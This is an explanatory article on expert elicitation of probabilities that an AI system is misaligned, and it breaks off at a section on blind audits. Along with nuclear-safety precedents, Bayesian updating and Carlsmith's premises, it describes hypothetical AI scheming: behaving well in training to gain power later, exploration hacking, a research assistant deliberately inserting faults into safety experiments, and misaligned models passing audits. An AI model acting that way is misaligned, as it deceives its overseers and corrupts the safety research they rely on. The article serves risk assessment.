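# Structured expert elicitation of priors and likelihoods for AI misalignment

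## Why probabilities of misalignment have to be elicited

Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for obtaining, testing and combining probability estimates from experts. Analysts use it when they cannot estimate probabilities from records of past cases. Researchers in nuclear safety, volcanology, public health and ecology have contributed to these methods, and AI safety researchers now face the same kind of problem in estimating the probability that a particular AI system is misaligned.

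A system is misaligned if it has aims or dispositions that conflict with what its developers intend. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give as examples aims that involve subverting human oversight and gaining power. (In a safety case, a developer lays out step by step why the evidence justifies using a system for a particular purpose.) They focus on the danger that an AI research assistant inside an AI company sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. The general definition also covers much milder cases, such as a chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery. This is one reason each elicitation needs its own, narrower definition.

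Scheming is the hardest kind of misalignment to measure. A scheming system is misaligned but behaves well in training or tests so that it can gain power or pursue its own aims later. Buhl and colleagues find scheming hard to formalise and try to build their safety argument without it. They still have to address a related problem, "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids strategies that would earn high reward so that training does not reinforce them.

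### Why there is no frequency to look up

An insurer can estimate the probability that a driver will crash this year by dividing crashes by drivers. Nobody can do this for AI misalignment, partly because there are too few separately trained systems. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a million conversations with copies of one model still provide evidence about only one system. The designs also keep changing. A new model may differ from its predecessor in size, training method and the tools it can operate, so even a perfect record for the old model would describe a different system.

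Reactor analysts had more data to work with. In *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the risk of severe accidents at five power plants. Its analysts could take many of the accident frequencies from plant statistics and other published figures, and needed experts only for the rest.

The worst obstacle is that the failures may stay hidden. AI systems sometimes behave in ways nobody wanted, and these incidents are evidence, but it is often unclear whether the system had a conflicting aim or made a mistake. A system that has schemed successfully so far has no known incidents. A count of known cases could therefore be far too low, and we couldn't tell from the count how far.

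Forecasters of elections or wars eventually learn whether they were right. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, separate such forecasts from quantities such as the probability that an attacker with given skills breaks into a given target. That probability is a rate that depends on the assumptions, and one successful break-in is compatible with a wide range of rates. Misalignment fits neither description very well. As with an election, there is a fact of the matter, because a particular system either has the conflicting aims or lacks them, but people may never observe it.

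### Probability as degree of belief

Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, a manual written for the European Commission, define a probability as one person's degree of belief, which an observer can measure from the person's choices. Someone who is indifferent between betting on an event and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls in 100 gives that event a probability of 10%. Such beliefs can coincide with observed frequencies where good statistics exist, but the definition does not require statistics, so it can apply to misalignment even if the probability of misalignment is not a frequency.

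Cooke and Goossens openly state that, in the theory of rational decision, one person's probability is as good as another's, so rationality alone cannot require two people to adopt the same one. Observations can bring their probabilities closer together, but we lack decisive observations about misalignment.

Some people's probabilities still match the world better than others'. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates it with two imaginary forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using ten levels from 5% to 95% for 100 days each. For the first forecaster, rain falls on 5 of the 100 days at the 5% level, 15 of the 100 at the 15% level, and so on, so her calibration is perfect. For the second, rain falls on none of the days he rates below 50%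 and on every day he rates above it. He is much better at telling wet days from dry ones, but his calibration is terrible because, for example, it never rains on the days he gives a 45% chance.

Checking calibration directly requires many cases with known outcomes, and people who judge misalignment have almost none. The usual substitute is to score experts on seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

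### Bayes' rule in odds form

A degree of belief should move when evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. Write M for the hypothesis that the system is misaligned and E for a piece of evidence, say a clean result on a safety test. Four terms are needed:

- The *prior* is the probability of M before taking E into account.
- A *likelihood* is the probability of seeing E if a given hypothesis is true. There is one for M and one for its rival, that the system is not misaligned.
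- The *likelihood ratio* is the likelihood under M divided by the likelihood under the rival. It measures how strongly E favours M.
- The *posterior* is the probability of M after taking E into account.

Bayes' rule in its ordinary form reads P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E), where the upright bar means "given". The same formula holds for "not M". Dividing the first by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is hard to judge, and leaves the odds form:

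P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 10% probability that a system is misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 9. The system then passes a test that the panel thinks an aligned system would pass 90% of the time and a misaligned one 45% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 2, so the posterior odds are 1 to 18, and the posterior probability of misalignment is 1/19, or about 5.3%.

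Bayes' rule only combines probabilities that someone has to supply, and both the 10% and the 45% in the example are judgments. Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and measure how often it passes the test, but they still have to judge whether it resembles a model that became misaligned by accident. The rule also does little to resolve large disagreements about priors. If two experts agree on the likelihood ratio but their prior odds differ by a factor of 100, their posterior odds will differ by the same factor.

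### What makes an elicitation structured

People can estimate these probabilities casually or with some discipline. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) reserves the term "expert elicitation" for judgment that analysts obtain through a formal, structured process. The four most important features are that the analysts choose the experts, ask each the same fixed questions, record the reasons for each answer, and state the rule they use to combine the answers.

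The NRC wants an expert panel to be an adequate sample of the technical community, with members who disclose conflicts of interest and speak for themselves, not for their employers. Such a panel is harder to assemble for AI than for most subjects, because many of the people who know a leading model best work for the company that sells it.

The case for fixed questions rests on Cooke and Goossens's distinction between uncertainty, which observation removes, and ambiguity, which agreement about the meaning of words removes. If one expert says 5% and another 50% when asked about "misalignment", they may disagree about the system or mean different things by the word. The analyst can tell which only by asking a precise question. Recording the experts' reasons lets an outsider see what an estimate depends on, and stating the rule for combining estimates stops the analyst from favouring the answers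 that suit the client.

An opinion survey lacks most of this. It goes to as many people as will reply, and they typically answer in a few minutes, using whatever evidence they happen to know and their own reading of the terms. The result describes what a profession thinks. An elicitation asks fewer people to do much more work on a shared body of evidence, and its result is meant to estimate something about the system itself. The two methods can overlap, though. The NRC describes its goal as capturing the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, which seems close to the goal of a survey, though with better preparation. Analysts who weight experts by their test scores have moved further from surveying opinion.

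A single quoted estimate is even weaker. If a well-known researcher tells an interviewer that there is a 10% chance of misaligned AI, the listener does not learn which system the figure is about, what would count as misalignment, or what evidence the researcher has already taken into account. The last omission makes the figure nearly useless as a prior, because anyone who updates it with the likelihood ratio of a new test result may be counting the same evidence twice.

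Cooke and Goossens deny that elicitation aims to make people agree about uncertainty, and the NRC does not require consensus. The NRC does insist that elicitation is no substitute for data and should be used only when sufficient data cannot reasonably be obtained. It also warns against elicitation where there are too few experts to represent the field. Misalignment easily meets the condition about scarce data, but it is much less clear whether there are enough experts, meaning people whose judgment on this question deserves trust.

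### From RAND to the nuclear regulators

Expert elicitation goes back to the 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method, which collects anonymous estimates from experts over several rounds. Expert probabilities then became part of official risk analysis through work on nuclear safety. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that by early 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern plant had thousands of safety components, and nobody could estimate the probability of a major accident by counting past ones.

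The 1975 Reactor Safety Study relied heavily on expert judgment, and a review committee criticised the study three years later. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, a conference paper on the successor study, the 1975 study did not comprehensively analyse its own uncertainty, and the later study adopted a formal procedure in response to the committee's criticisms. Hora and Iman (1989) also trace the new method to earlier criticism, which had shown the need for principles such as choosing experts with diverse opinions and using up-to-date techniques to elicit probabilities.

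The successor was the study of five plants, NUREG-1150, which the NRC published in final form in December 1990 after two drafts. The frequencies in it are too low to estimate by waiting for data. In one example display, the mean frequency of core damage is 4.5 in a million per reactor-year, or about once in 220,000 years for a single reactor. According to Lorenz and Fritz, experts estimated hundreds of quantities for the study. The formal panels took only those that had the largest uncertainties, mattered most to the risk and lacked widely accepted data. These included the pressure at which a containment building fails and the probability that hydrogen burns before the reactor vessel breaks open.

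Seven panels of 3 to 10 experts did this work. (Lorenz and Fritz mention several hundred experts, but seven panels of this size have at most 70 seats.) Members came from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis trained them, warned them about overconfidence, and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers. The experts then had one to four months to prepare their analyses. At a final meeting they explained their methods but did not discuss their judgments, because people in groups tend to shift their answers towards one another without noticing. Staff then interviewed the experts, nearly always one at a time, averaged their answers with equal weights, and sent each expert the write-up of their own judgment to check.

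The reactor panels are the main precedent for eliciting probabilities of misalignment, but the precedent applies only in part. Although the panels had never seen the accidents they were assessing, they had experiments and computer simulations of the physics to interpret. Experts on misalignment have test results but no comparable body of theory for interpreting them.

### The order of the steps

Between 1990 and 1999 the European Commission and the NRC ran a joint study of uncertainty in the models that predict the consequences of reactor accidents. Out of it came the manual by Cooke and Goossens, which sets out a full elicitation in fifteen steps. In the vocabulary of misalignment they run as follows:

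1. Define the case: which quantities are uncertain, whether existing data could settle them, and what measurement would settle them if someone could carry it out.
2. Identify the target questions, which the study is meant to answer.
3. Write the questions that the experts will actually receive. These differ from the target questions wherever a target is not something an expert could in principle observe.
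4. Find the seed questions.
5. Draw up a list of possible experts.
6. Select the panel from it.
7. Write the document that sets out the questions and the format of the answers.
8. Try the whole exercise out in a dry run.
9. Train the experts in stating probabilities.
10. Hold the elicitation session.
11. Combine the answers.
12. Examine how far the experts differ, and how much the result changes when the analyst leaves out an expert or a seed question.
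13. Give the experts feedback.
14. Translate the answers into the target quantities, where step 3 made the two differ.
15. Document everything.

The first seven steps may be repeated several times before the dry run. The NRC guidance has ten steps in a broadly similar order, with two differences that matter for a subject as unsettled as misalignment. After the analysts form the expert panel, its members help refine the questions, so they can object to a definition before anyone asks them for a number. Peer reviewers also follow the process from the planning stage, when there is still time to fix a bad question.

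## Turning misalignment into questions experts can answer

Experts can read the same question differently, even in subjects much better defined than misalignment. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes an elicitation about two flame retardants, after which the experts warned that how each of them read the questions may have influenced the answers.

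Vague words in the answers cause similar problems. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that a member would call "likely" varied across the committee by four orders of magnitude. Asking experts for numbers solves that problem, but vague wording in the question has to be fixed separately.

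### The clarity test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every past and future event and measurable quantity but has no judgment. A question passes this clarity test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Howard (1988) explains in *Decision Analysis* that the test ensures people know what they are talking about, whatever they go on to say about it.

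However much the clairvoyant knows about the weather, they can't answer "Will the weather be bad tomorrow?" without a definition of "bad". They can answer "Will the gauge at Bristol airport record at least 1 mm of rain tomorrow?"

The clairvoyant could not answer "Is this model misaligned?" without first asking whether "this model" means the trained network alone or the product with its instructions and tools, and how strong a conflicting disposition has to be before it counts. The word "aims" causes the most trouble. The clairvoyant knows every number inside the network and every output it will ever produce, but would still need judgment to decide whether some pattern in them amounts to an aim. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which describes the practice of the European Food Safety Authority, requires a quantity that someone could in principle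 observe. For misalignment, this means asking about behaviour that would reveal the aim rather than about the aim itself.

### Rewriting the question

Suppose a company wants to use a new model as a research assistant, and worries that the model will sabotage safety research.

The analyst first defines "this model" as the network that the company froze on 1 March 2027, running under the company's standard instructions and with permission to edit its research code. Versions that the company trains further after that date don't count.

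The analyst also has to specify the behaviour. "Will the model insert faults into safety experiments?" is a poor proxy for misalignment, because honest mistakes are also faults. Adding "deliberately" would bring back the clairvoyant's difficulty. The analyst could instead count a type of fault only if, in a trial of 1,000 coding tasks under each condition, the model inserts it at least five times as often when told that nobody will review the code. This criterion is observable, but it would include a model that is merely careless when unsupervised and miss a schemer that suspected a trap. The panel can debate these flaws before anyone gives an estimate.

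The harm needs a threshold. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, counts failures as high-impact if they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. A threshold that looks sensible can turn out to be useless. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, originally set the floor for "catastrophic" financial loss at $10 billion. Pilot testing showed that this was too low, because existing estimates already put current damage above it. For the research assistant, the harm could be that another AI system passes a safety check but fails when someone removes the fault and repeats the check.

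Then the analyst fixes the deployment. Morgan illustrates the need with a colleague's drive to the airport, for which the question has to specify normal traffic, with no major accidents, ice storms or presidential motorcades. Here the equivalent conditions are who uses the model and what monitoring is in place. Last comes the period, which can change the answer a lot. A constant 1% chance per year is a 9.6% chance over ten years. The finished question reads:

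> Between 1 April 2027 and 31 March 2028, while only the company's own staff use the frozen network, under its standard instructions and current monitoring, will the network insert a fault of the defined type that causes at least one AI system to pass a safety check that the system fails when someone removes the fault and repeats the check?

The clairvoyant could answer this question, but its subject is much narrower. Carlsmith encourages others to define his premises more precisely, but warns that too much precision can artificially shrink the set of scenarios. Here, "no" is the right answer for a well-behaved model, but also for a badly misaligned one whose faults the monitoring always catches. An analyst who cares about the model's dispositions therefore needs a second question about the trial itself that doesn't involve a harm threshold or monitoring.

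### A fact, a rate and a forecast

In discussions of misalignment, people use the word "probability" for at least three different things. The first is uncertainty about a fact about a single model, where 10% expresses only ignorance. The second is a rate across training runs, such as the share of networks that would have a given disposition if a company repeated the same training many times from different random starting points. The third is a forecast about the world, such as the chance that misaligned systems will cause $1 trillion of damage by some date.

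Confusing the fact with the rate can cause serious errors. Suppose an expert gives a 25% probability that a training recipe produces a scheming model. She may believe that chance details decide the outcome of each run, and that one run in four produces a schemer. Or she may believe that the recipe either always produces schemers or never does, and give "always" a probability of 25%. Both beliefs give the same probability for one model, but the probability that two separately trained models both scheme is 1/16 on the first belief and 1/4 on the second. If investigators prove that one of the two schemes, the probability for the other stays at 25% on the first belief and rises to 100% on the second.

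A single number can't distinguish these beliefs, so an analyst who wants a rate should ask the expert how probable different values of it are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* makes a similar distinction, treating its experts' intervals as uncertainty about a parameter rather than real variation in it. The question also has to define which training runs the rate covers, because a rate for repeated runs of one recipe is weak evidence about next year's model, trained with a new recipe.

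A forecast about the world also depends on what people do with the models. It can be low even when each model is likely to be misaligned, because companies may catch the problem or decline to deploy. It can also be much higher than the probability for any one model. If ten companies each deploy a model with a 10% chance of being misaligned, the probability that at least one is misaligned is 65% if the chances are independent, but only 10% if the models are either all misaligned or all aligned. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model should not use a forecast about the world as its prior for that model.

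### Which evidence a prior leaves out

Morgan describes a subjective probability as a belief informed by all the formal and informal evidence a person has. An expert who simply states a probability is therefore giving a posterior given everything she has read so far. It is a prior only relative to evidence she hasn't used yet.

In the earlier example, a clean test result with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2 lowered a panel's 10% to about 5.3%. If the panel had already taken the result into account when it said 10%, the answer is still 10%. Its probability before the test would then have been about 18%, since dividing the odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio gives 2 to 9. The error from counting evidence twice grows quickly with more evidence. With five such independent tests, an analyst who counted them all twice would report about 0.35% instead of the panel's 10%.

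So the question has to state a cut-off for the evidence experts may use. For instance, it might allow the description of the training method and all public results on earlier models, but no test results or transcripts from the new one. The cleanest way to enforce this is to ask before the tests take place. Otherwise, the experts have to imagine not knowing what they know, which people find difficult, or the analyst has to work backwards to the prior using likelihoods that are also elicited.

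A later estimate by Carlsmith is a good example of a probability stated with its conditions. In a report on scheming, he gave a roughly 25% chance that a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. The estimate is for a model that coherently pursues goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. Its developers have trained it by standard methods, first to predict data and then with human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. Carlsmith also assumed that AI development would look broadly as it did in 2023, and that nobody had strong tools for reading a model's internal reasoning.

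This 25% doesn't apply directly to an existing model. An analyst who thinks a model has a 40% chance of meeting all the conditions gets 10% from that case (40% × 25%), and still has to estimate the risk if the model doesn't meet them. Carlsmith thought that training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk and that greater capability would increase it. His estimate already reflects his theoretical arguments, so an analyst can't count them again as evidence.

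### Concepts before numbers

Experts may reject the terms of even a precise question. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) tried to find out how experts think about the subject before asking them for probabilities. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project (2022)*, maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

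The project built the map in software that can calculate with probabilities. Each node is a hypothesis or a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. An arrow from one node to another means learning about the first should change the probability of the second, even if the first doesn't cause it. For example, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. That affects how fast its abilities could grow, and so the probability of catastrophe. The final nodes represent failures, such as misaligned AI gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, or a gradual loss of human control.

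The team planned to have experts assign probabilities to the nodes and then compute the results by repeated random sampling. Users could replace the experts' figures with their own. But the team decided that ordinary elicitation was premature. For example, asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is unhelpful if respondents define it differently or reject the concept. The team also cited "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, possibly not the one used in training. Researchers disputed the definition, and people not already worried about the problem were unlikely to know the term well enough to answer usefully, so a survey about mesa-optimizers would over-represent those who were already worried.

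To deal with this, the team used card sorting, a method borrowed from sociology and anthropology. Each participant groups cards with AI safety terms in whatever way seems useful, explaining why as they go. Participants may add missing terms or copy a card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer asks how the participant understands a term, why two cards belong together, and whether other people would agree. Comparing the groupings across experts should show where their concepts differ.

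The team had tried the method only internally when it described it, and had found no clear way to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion. It also acknowledged that it might learn little from the exercise. The exercise is still worth trying, because spending an hour with the cards is better than collecting a whole panel's estimates that nobody can compare.

Morgan uses cards differently. His experts first help to list factors that might influence the quantity in question. Each expert then sorts the factors by how strongly they influence it, and again by how much they contribute to the uncertainty about it. This helps with disagreements that remain after everyone has understood the words. Such disagreements are also common in AI safety. *Quantitative cruxes and evidence in Alignment* attributes some of the field's misunderstandings to differing intuitions about underlying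 quantities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Breaking a large question into smaller ones can also expose where people disagree. In the best-known attempt for AI risk, Carlsmith estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His argument concerns what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.

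Each probability below is conditional on all the premises above it.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
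| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Much of the technical dispute is about the third premise. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. He is much less sure that it will be difficult to build one that behaves acceptably in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system deceives its developers. On the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control.

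He called the total of about 5% unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to the first five premises, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to double the product.

Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and the clarity test shows where. Premise 2 sets no threshold for "strong incentives". The clairvoyant could measure most of premise 4, but deciding whether the damage came from "problems with their objectives" would still take judgment. Premise 6 depends on what makes a future valuable, which facts alone can't settle, so a panel of technical experts has no special authority on it.

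Other versions of the argument aren't interchangeable with his. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI (2023)* uses closely related claims but separates goal-directedness from awareness of being an AI system. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* states the premises unconditionally. This works for examining whether each premise is true, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives the right overall probability only if the premises are independent.

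### The dispute over multiplying premises

Critics of this kind of estimate argue that the result can depend heavily on the number of premises. Carlsmith cites the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each additional premise lowers the overall estimate. An expert who never goes above 90% will give a ten-premise argument at most a 35% chance, even if the right probability is 99% for each premise and about 90% overall.

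Carlsmith accepts that the bias is possible, but replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and a flaw in one method of estimation doesn't show that another is better. The opposite bias is also possible, since someone who lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and cautiously gives each a 5% probability arrives at a total of about 40%.

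As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He also reworded it positively, as a series of ways things could turn out fine, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had deliberately made his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six premises. A panel could test the effect better by giving half its members the short version and half the long one, before either group sees the other version.

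The premises also depend on one another, and an expert may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith says premise 4 is much more likely if premises 2 and 3 are true, because people are then probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to deploy. An expert who forgot this and replaced Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 with 30% would get a total of 2.4%. Dependence can also lower a probability. For example, a trillion-dollar failure might frighten governments into bans that make premise 5 less likely.

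The standard remedy, which Carlsmith adopted, is to ask for the probability of each premise conditional on the earlier ones being true. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends eliciting one correlated quantity conditionally on another, and Soares and colleagues, in an *Authors' Response* to critics of their health-economics study, reject eliciting such quantities as if they were independent. Conditional questions make the multiplication valid, because the probability that A and B are both true is always P(A) × P(B | A). But an expert may answer without really imagining A. One way to check is to have her describe the world in which the earlier premises hold before she gives the next number.

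Another objection is that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive, or a less advanced system might seek power. Carlsmith agrees that the product of his premise probabilities is, given those probabilities, a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two. An analyst can avoid relying on such an adjustment by also asking experts directly for the probability of the catastrophe. If an expert's direct answer is 20% but her premises multiply to 5%, she has to name the routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out or change some of her numbers.

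## Eliciting how strongly evidence bears on misalignment

After experts give a prior, they still have to judge how far each new piece of evidence should move it. Asking them for likelihoods separates the strength of the evidence from the prior. If they only read the evidence and stated a new probability, nobody could tell whether a low figure came from reassuring evidence or from a low prior.

### Which way round to ask

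Evidence about misalignment can come from an audit, which is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually before release. The analyst asks each expert how likely the model would be to pass the audit if it were misaligned, and how likely if it were not.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for arguing that engineered systems are safe, gives two reasons for asking how probable a concrete observation is given a claim, rather than how probable the claim is given the observation. People often find the first probability easier to estimate. The question also follows the order of cause and effect, since a model's aims influence the audit result and not the other way round.

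When asked how likely a misaligned model is to pass a test, experts often give the probability that a model that passed is misaligned, without noticing the difference. An expert who trusts the model may say 5% in this second sense. If the prior is 10% and aligned models pass 95% of the time, an analyst who treats her 5% as the likelihood will calculate a posterior of 0.6%. This counts the expert's trust in the model twice, in both the prior and the likelihood.

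As with Carlsmith's premises, an expert may answer without really imagining the hypothesis. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that hypotheses are easy to imagine in textbook examples, because everyone has met sick people. No expert has knowingly encountered a highly capable schemer, so one who finds the idea absurd may picture a cartoon villain that any audit would catch, and overstate how strongly passing an audit counts against misalignment. The description she gives beforehand should therefore cover the misaligned model's goals and what it knows about audits.

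### Two likelihoods or one ratio

Only the ratio of the likelihoods enters Bayes' rule, so the analyst could ask directly how many times more probable a pass is if the model is aligned than if it is misaligned. This takes one question instead of two, and it is sometimes the only sensible way to ask. No expert can estimate the probability that a model would write one particular 2,000-word transcript, which is tiny under any hypothesis, but she may have a view on whether a scheming model would be three times as likely as an aligned one to write something like it.

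For a test with a few possible results, eliciting the two likelihoods is better than eliciting only their ratio, because the ratio for a pass doesn't determine the ratio for a failure. If aligned models pass 95% of the time and misaligned ones 50%, a pass is 1.9 times as probable for an aligned model, and a failure is ten times as probable for a misaligned one. If the pass rates are 9.5% and 5%, the ratio for a pass is still 1.9, but a failure is almost no evidence either way because nearly every model fails.

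Separate likelihoods are also easier to check. The developer can compare the figure for aligned models with results from models it has good reason to trust, and the figure for misaligned models with results from models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. If the analyst collects both figures for every possible result before the audit, the experts can't adjust them to suit the actual result.

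### One audit, then another

Under the panel's 10% prior, 100 of 1,000 models would be misaligned and 900 would be aligned. An aligned model passes the audit with probability 0.95 and a misaligned one with probability 0.5, so 855 aligned models and 50 misaligned ones would pass. The posterior probability that a passing model is misaligned is therefore 50/905, or about 5.5%.

If the audit is weaker and a misaligned model passes with probability 0.9, 90 misaligned models pass along with the 855 aligned ones, and the posterior probability of misalignment is 90 out of 945, or about 9.5%. Both audits pass 95% of aligned models, and a press release could describe the two results in the same words, but passing the stronger audit nearly halves the probability of misalignment, while passing the weaker one barely changes it.

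A pass can't lower the probability of misalignment much unless misaligned models rarely pass. To lower it from 10% to 1%, the first audit would have to catch at least 91% of misaligned models.

Now suppose the model passes a second audit with the same pass rates. If the results are independent once we know whether the model is misaligned, 25 of the 50 misaligned models and about 812 of the 855 aligned ones pass again, and the posterior falls to about 3.0%. If the second audit always gives the same result as the first, every model that passed once passes again and the posterior stays at 5.5%.

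The analyst can't tell from the 50% pass rate which case applies. Every misaligned model may have an even chance of slipping up in each audit, so that more audits help, or half of misaligned models may always slip up and the other half never, so that a second audit adds no information. The LessWrong essay compares this with medical tests. A patient who is ill but tests negative may well test negative again on the same kind of test, so doctors follow up with a different kind.

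Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds. With C for the claim that the model is aligned, and E1 and E2 for the two passes:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The second pass adds most when it would be surprising given only the first pass, but unsurprising if the model were also known to be aligned. In the independent case, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.925, or about 1.027, which raises the probability that the model is aligned from 94.5% to 97.0%. If the second audit is a repeat, the right-hand side is 1, so the probability stays at 94.5%. The practical question for a panel is therefore, "If this model were misaligned and had passed the first audit, how likely would it be to pass the second?"

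### Measuring the weight of evidence

Safety engineers also want to compare pieces of evidence without committing themselves to a prior. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea of measuring the weight of evidence to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. There are several measures. For a claim C and evidence E:

- Good's measure is log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim.
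- The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for evidence that doesn't discriminate.
- The Keynes measure is log [P(C | E) / P(C)].
- The Eells measure is P(C | E) − P(C).

The table applies them to a pass in each of the two audits above. C is the claim that the model is aligned, its prior is 90%, and logarithms are to base 10.

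| Measure | Misaligned models pass 50% of the time | Misaligned models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.28 | 0.023 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| Keynes | 0.021 | 0.0023 |
| Eells | 0.045 | 0.0048 |

The first two measures depend only on the likelihoods, and they always rank evidence in the same order. The other two also depend on the prior. Lowering the prior from 90% to 50% raises the Eells measure of the stronger audit from 0.045 to 0.155. Experts with very different priors can therefore agree on Good's measure while disagreeing on Eells's, which makes Good's more useful for a divided panel. Good's measure is also additive, so two independent passes of the stronger audit have a combined weight of 0.56.

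Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these measures. They prefer judgments such as "low" or "high", and think the main benefit comes from having to consider the opposite claim. In their example, engineers check the software that decides whether test results are correct, and it performs well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, this result is no evidence about the changed requirements, and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure for those is zero, even though the evidence seems strong at first. The same question of what has changed applies when a developer cites its last model's clean audit in support of its new model.

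Rough verbal ratings are enough to identify worthless evidence, but a developer whose decision depends on whether a 10% risk has fallen to 5% or 9% still needs numbers.

### The lesson from forensic science

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about who should supply the likelihood ratio. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) criticises the practice of letting jurors multiply their own prior odds by the expert's ratio, which it calls "Deferential Bayes". This departs from Bayesian reasoning, which requires jurors to use a ratio that reflects their own uncertainty, not the expert's.

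A juror's evidence is the expert's testimony, and its strength depends on how much more often the expert gives such testimony when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a fingerprint examiner testifies that a match is 100 times as probable if the suspect left the print as if someone else did. In earlier tests where the organisers knew the answers, she made statements this strong in 60 of 100 cases where the prints came from the same person and in 3 of 100 where they didn't. The juror's ratio should then be about 20, not 100. If the examiner has never taken such tests, the juror has very little basis for choosing a ratio, however confident the examiner sounds.

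Lund and Iyer also object to the question "Has this method been validated?", because a yes-or-no answer leaves out how many trials were run, under what conditions, and with what results. An examiner who made no errors in many realistic trials deserves more weight than one who made several errors in a few.

If an expert says that a clean audit makes misalignment ten times less likely, her statement likewise deserves as much weight as similar statements have earned when checked, and hardly any have been checked. (A later section discusses whether audits can provide questions for testing experts.) Outside checks are rare even for published research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found no independent replication, third-party audit or external test of any paper's central claim. The sample was small and only one person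 coded it, and the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as about 28%.

### Blind audits of deliberately misaligned models

The closest thing to validation data comes from exercises in which one team trains models to misbehave and another tries to identify them. The identifying teams' results range from perfect to worse than guessing.

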